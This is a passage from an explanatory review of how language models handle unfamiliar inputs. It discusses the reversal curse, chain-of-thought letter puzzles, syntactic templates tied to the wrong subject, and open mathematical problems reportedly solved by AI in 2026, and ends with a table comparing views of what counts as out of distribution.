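- A different training objective can fix the behaviour. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words and trained models to fill them in from the context on both sides. Two such models scored 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed celebrity facts, while ordinary next-token training stayed near zero. If training never hid the name, both scores fell to 0%.
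- A small change to the data can help without any reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at the activations of the repaired models. In one model, the activations for a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts, which suggests that the model had stored two separate facts instead of learning that one implies the other. Ma and colleagues' result is better evidence that a model can infer one direction from the other. But their proof covers only a one-layer Transformer in which the reverse relation is represented as the exact opposite of the forward one, and the model still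 got half the questions wrong in their main experiment. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

The reversal curse and the unusual tokenisations are strong evidence against the first view. Both involve strings that the training set lacks, but Qwen lost 7% of its score on unusual tokenisations, while GPT-3 lost nearly all of its score on reversed questions. The third view fits better if we describe the learned pattern as "name to description", but we need an experiment like the reversal test to know that the pattern has a direction.

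### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that the method works only near the training distribution. They trained models from scratch on puzzles in which the model applies two operations to a short string of letters and writes the result of each. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so COLD becomes PBYQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so COLD becomes OLDC.

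They then changed the puzzles in three ways.

Models trained on letter puzzles made errors when the task was unfamiliar. They solved every puzzle whose combination of operations had appeared in training. When training included every pair of operations except "move the first letter, then do it again", they solved only 0.01% of the puzzles that used the missing pair. They wrote the first step correctly but gave the wrong answer. When one or both of the operations were new, they solved none.

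Inputs of an unfamiliar length can cause errors. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters so that the result had four. Models trained on puzzles that all had the same number of steps also failed on puzzles with a different number.

Changing the question's format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations had a much larger effect than changes to the surrounding words.

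A model's written steps can also be misleading. The two operations give the same result in either order, since COLD becomes BYQP both ways. Models trained on one order and tested on the other gave the right answer with the wrong steps every time. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a similar gap between steps and answers in a 2024 experiment, where strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

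The failures on new operations are weak evidence about reasoning. If a model has never seen the symbol for an operation, it can't work out from the puzzle what the operation does, and neither could a person with the same examples. The missing pair is a fairer test, because the model had seen both operations and could have applied the familiar one twice. But with only three training combinations, a model can get every training example right by learning each combination as a separate procedure. In the regression experiments described earlier, models began to solve new tasks only after training on thousands of different ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning fixed the failure quickly, even when the new combination made up only about 0.015% of the data. They interpret this as pattern matching, but it could also mean that the models had nearly learned to combine the operations.

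In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that such puzzles involve reasoning. Each puzzle has one fixed procedure, so a model can't notice that an approach is failing and switch to another, which reasoning models constantly do in ordinary language. Goedecke also argues that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to show what large ones can do. He adds that people also reason badly outside their own field, so the paper needed a comparison with people.

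Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends across model sizes when they trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned existing models of 8 and 14 billion on the same puzzles. However, narrow fine-tuning can teach even a large model a narrow procedure, so this doesn't show how the same model would reason about a problem stated in plain English.

Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiments. They prove that a model's average loss on test data is at most its training loss, plus a small term for sample size, plus twice the largest possible loss multiplied by the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. That distance is 1 whenever the distributions have no inputs in common, which makes the limit at least twice the largest possible loss, so it rules nothing out. The distance is also 1 between normally and unusually tokenised text, where Qwen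 did well, so it can't distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. The rule-extrapolation tests also showed that small models can sometimes follow a rule on prompts outside their training support.

### Sentence templates tied to the wrong subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a case in which every part of the input is familiar and only the combination is new. They call a common sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb, a *syntactic template*. If questions about geography nearly always follow one template, a model may learn to treat that template as a sign that the question is about geography. One model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

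To study this under control, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on about 21,600 statements in four subject areas, with a separate template for each kind of fact. The templates all said only that two things were connected, for example that one "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. They then tested the models on facts in their usual template and in one from another area. These are the scores for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

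| Wording of the template | Usual subject | Another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the template came from another subject, although the template's meaning hardly changed. Replacing words with their opposites did not affect accuracy as long as the template matched the subject, even though it changed the meaning. Larger models had the same problem. Random words sharply lowered accuracy, so the models must also have relied on fluent wording, not just the order of parts of speech.

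The evidence from models that Shaib and colleagues had not fine-tuned is mixed. When OLMo 2 judged the sentiment of tweets, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 if synonyms appeared in a template from another area. When Llama 4 Maverick judged whether one sentence follows from another, the same change lowered its score only from 0.84 to 0.81. On the tweets, Llama scored 0.83 with random words but only 0.33 with synonyms, and neither templates nor meaning easily explains that gap. It is also unclear what a model should say to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", since a person who had to guess the intended question might answer "France" too.

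The fnurzle was also a new combination of familiar parts, and the model handled it well. The difference may be that Shaib and colleagues' training data rewarded the wrong association. The template always identified the subject in training, so relying on it lowered the loss, just as copying the next number did in the path-star task. Under the third view, an input from another subject breaks a pattern that the model learned, though not one that a person would have wanted it to learn.

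### Problems with no published solution

In 2026, language models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, which suggests that they can handle more than problems close to solved examples. On November 23, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) settled a question that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The new algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the researchers who posted the algorithm credited AI with its main ideas.

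It was one of a series of such results. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* mentions ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had solved. The time needed to multiply matrices grows as a power of their size, and Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lowered the best known exponent to just under 2.372 in August and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, had thought that 2.25 might be the best possible but had never considered that someone might prove it, as OpenAI did in November.

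Another result contradicted the *exponential-time hypothesis* of 1999, from which many papers had derived other results. The hypothesis is that, for a formula made of simple true-or-false conditions, deciding whether all the conditions can be true at once takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved it false in October by giving a faster algorithm, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Training text must contain far more papers that rely on the hypothesis than papers that try to refute it, so a model that only reproduced the most common conclusions would have been unlikely to find this result.

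These results refute any general claim that chain-of-thought reasoning fails without a solved example to imitate. The proofs may well have combined familiar techniques and so been close to the training distribution, which would fit the third view. But defending the claim this way is circular unless someone can identify such problems in advance. The proofs also count against the strong form of the argument that errors compound, since a long proof has to be right at every essential step.

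New theorems proved by language models don't show that models are reliable on unfamiliar problems. The experiments on letter puzzles and reversed facts report how often models failed, while announcements of new theorems usually leave out the problems that the model couldn't solve. People can also check proofs and reject the wrong ones, so a model that rarely produces a correct proof can still succeed if it makes enough attempts. A user who asks one question and can't check the answer needs a much more reliable model. The models that proved theorems were also far larger than those that failed in the experiments and had much more training in reasoning, so the results don't contradict each other.

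In the table, "out" means that a view counts the input as out of distribution, and "in" means that it doesn't.

| Case | What happened | Missing from the training text | Rare for the source | Breaks a learned pattern | Caused by the model's own text | Depends on the training stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark whose words are rarer in the corpus | Usually lower scores | Out for nearly all questions, whatever the score | Further out, which fits most scores | Unclear from word counts | In, since the models write little | Tested after pretraining only |
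| Unusual tokenisation | Small loss for the best chat model, collapse before post-training | Out | Out | In, if the model knows the spelling | Explains how misspellings build up | Explains why only some models fail |
| Known fact, reversed | Near 0% after fine-tuning, near 100% in the prompt | Out | Can be ordinary | Out, if the pattern has a direction | In, since the first name is wrong | Out for fine-tuning |
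| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% correct | Out | Out | Out, if the model learned whole pairs | In, since the first step is right | Out for the puzzle training |
| Template from another subject | Fall from 0.94 to 0.40 | Out | Out | Out, since the template signalled the subject | In, since the answer is short | Out for fine-tuning |
| Unsolved mathematical problem | Some solved, failure rate unknown | Solution out | Solution out | In, if known methods are enough | Long proofs should fail, but some succeed | Post-training on reasoning may help |
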